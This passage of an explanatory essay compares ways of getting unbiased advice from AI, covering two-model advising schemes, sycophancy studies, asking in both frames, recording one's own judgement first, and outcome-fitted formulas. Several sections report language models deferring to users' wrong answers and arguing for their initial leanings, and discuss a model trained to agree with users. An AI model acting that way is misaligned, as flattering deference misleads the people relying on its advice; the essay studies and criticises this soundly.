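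Amin, Yin and Khanna propose advising people with two models. One learns to copy people's answers on cases where people are confident, and the other learns the right answers on cases where they are unsure. For each case, the person sees the answer of whichever model is more confident. Amin, Yin and Khanna prove that a single model generally can't be best at both jobs. They tested the two-model approach on photographs of dog breeds and everyday objects, using simulated people who were right 65.1% of the time on their own.

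| Adviser | Adviser alone | Person with the adviser |
|---|---|---|
| One model trained for its own accuracy | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| The agreeing model only | 61.7% | 60.7% |
| The correcting model only | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| One model trained for the team's result | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| Both specialists, showing the more confident one | 82.6% | 75.1% |

The simulated people did best with the pair of specialists, but this isn't complementarity, because the two models alone were right 82.6% of the time. The simulated people also followed the trust rule that the researchers had designed the system for, so the experiment can't show whether real people behave that way. People did worse with the agreeing model alone than with no advice.

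The larger problem is that the proposal doesn't try to correct confident mistakes, on the assumption that a confident person won't change their mind anyway. But a shared bias often feels like common sense, so many biased judgements will be confident, and for these the system shows an answer from a model trained to match the person's judgement. A manager who feels certain about $70,000 will become more certain when a chatbot confirms it. Users who knew that one of the two models was trained to agree with them would have good reason to ignore its agreement, and they could lose the trust that the proposal depends on.

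### Changing how the person asks

The remaining remedies do not change the model. The simplest is for users to withhold their own guess, which removes their influence on the answer but does not correct a bias from training.

Experiments on sycophancy show why it helps to leave the user's own estimate out of the prompt. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) put a wrong opinion, such as "I believe the right answer is B", before each question, sometimes with a claim of expertise. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) summarises this line of work as finding that a user's opinion can override what the model has learned, whatever expertise the user claims, and that a first-person opinion sways the model more than one attributed to somebody else. So "a colleague suggested $70,000" should bias the answer less than "I was thinking of $70,000", but leaving the figure out is safer.

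Choosing a stronger model does not reliably prevent deference to a user's wrong answer. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) added a wrong answer and a reason for it to probability problems, and found that a model's resistance was only weakly related to how well it reasoned. DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 Plus were among the best at the problems but became highly vulnerable when the wrong answer came with a model-written justification. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) found that reasoning step by step made models defer less in most cases, though it sometimes made them defer when they would not have if they had answered directly. Deference rose markedly on questions without a single right answer, like the manager's.

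Sycophancy's effect on people's decisions is less certain than its effect on the advice. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), a chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it, but the paper concludes that a sycophantic conversation need not distort people's later decisions. Users lose nothing by withholding their guess from the model, so even a small chance of distortion is reason enough to do so.

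*Asking in both frames* targets the bias that comes from wording. The manager could ask about a 60% chance that the candidate refuses, and then, in a new conversation, about a 40% chance that the candidate accepts. In the study of 240 everyday risks, models changed their recommendation between such wordings in about a third of cases, so the check would often find an inconsistency. If the two wordings shift the answer equally far in opposite directions, the midpoint of the two answers is free of the effect. Asking both ways also reveals a model that prefers to say "no", because it will advise against both raising the offer and leaving it unchanged. But a changed answer shows only that the advice is unstable, and an unchanged one can still contain any bias that doesn't depend on wording. The study measured the models' answers, so it can't show whether people who run the check make better decisions.

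*Recording one's own judgement before seeing the model's answer* protects against a rise in error correlation. Shi and colleagues' data support this indirectly, since where the model was wrong, raters working alone gave many right answers that raters with its help did not. But people who have committed to an answer may move too little toward the model's. The ChatBench workers all answered before they saw the AI's response, and then gave it about a quarter of the weight it deserved. A company could avoid this by collecting the person's and the model's figures and averaging them itself.

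The protection may also wear off. In Glickman and Sharot's experiment, people's answers drifted towards the network's bias even when they gave them before seeing the network's answers. A manager who consults the same chatbot about every hire could end up writing down the chatbot's figure as their own.

### Evidence without a verdict

A chatbot could also point out relevant facts and leave the conclusion to the person. Guo, Hartline and colleagues tested this with 232 people who judged whether conversations between a user and a chatbot were toxic. Everyone saw the conversation and a recommendation based on one demographic group's ratings. Each person judged some conversations with no further help, some with findings from the trained model, some with findings from an older method, and some with a prediction from a model trained to give the answer.

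| Help | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.8% | 46.0% to 53.9% |
| Findings from the trained model | 60.9% | 56.7% to 65.1% |
| Findings from the older method | 48.0% | 44.0% to 51.9% |
| Direct prediction | 48.2% | 43.8% to 52.3% |

The direct prediction contained the most useful information, but it didn't help people. The findings came from a conversation they could already see, so the model helped by drawing attention to what mattered. The 11-point gain is the best result for any of the procedures, but people started at chance, and it will be harder to improve a competent person's judgement by as much. The right answer was defined as the majority opinion of a larger group of raters, so a bias that most people share would have counted as correct.

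Withholding the model's final answer isn't enough by itself. When BIT had Gemini ask reflective questions instead of giving answers, none of the four biases fell significantly. Gemini also gave no final answer when it filled in subtasks for Shi and colleagues' raters, but its help made their errors more like its own. The model in *ComplLLM* differed from both because it was trained on past outcomes to choose which facts to mention.

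### Learning from outcomes instead of text

The last option is to get the second opinion from a statistical model that was not trained on human writing or ratings. Joseph Simmons won his football contest this way, against colleagues who all leaned towards favourites. There is no reason to expect a formula fitted to game results to share the fans' bias.

The same approach can correct the person directly. In the survey experiments, fitting the human estimates to the known results cut their squared error by about half, from 10.4 to 5.24 on the scale used above. Adding a language model with the best prompt cut the remaining error by another 6.5%. The first correction is the best possible fit to those experiments, so one learned from old cases and applied to new ones would do somewhat worse.

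How much worse a correction does on new cases depends on whether they resemble the old ones. Byun and Wilder fitted a weighted combination of human and model estimates on all topics but one, then applied it to the remaining topic. For experiments on gender norms and on transgender rights, the combination worked about as well as one fitted to the topic itself. For experiments on immigration attitudes and on race, its squared error was six to seven times as large. Similarly, a correction that works for the manager's sales hires might fail for nurses.

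Whether a formula repeats its users' errors also depends on the outcome it is fitted to. If the manager's company fits a formula to the salaries it has paid, the formula will treat the managers' low figures as correct. A formula fitted to which offers candidates accepted would not have that problem, but it would estimate how little the company can pay, which is a different question.
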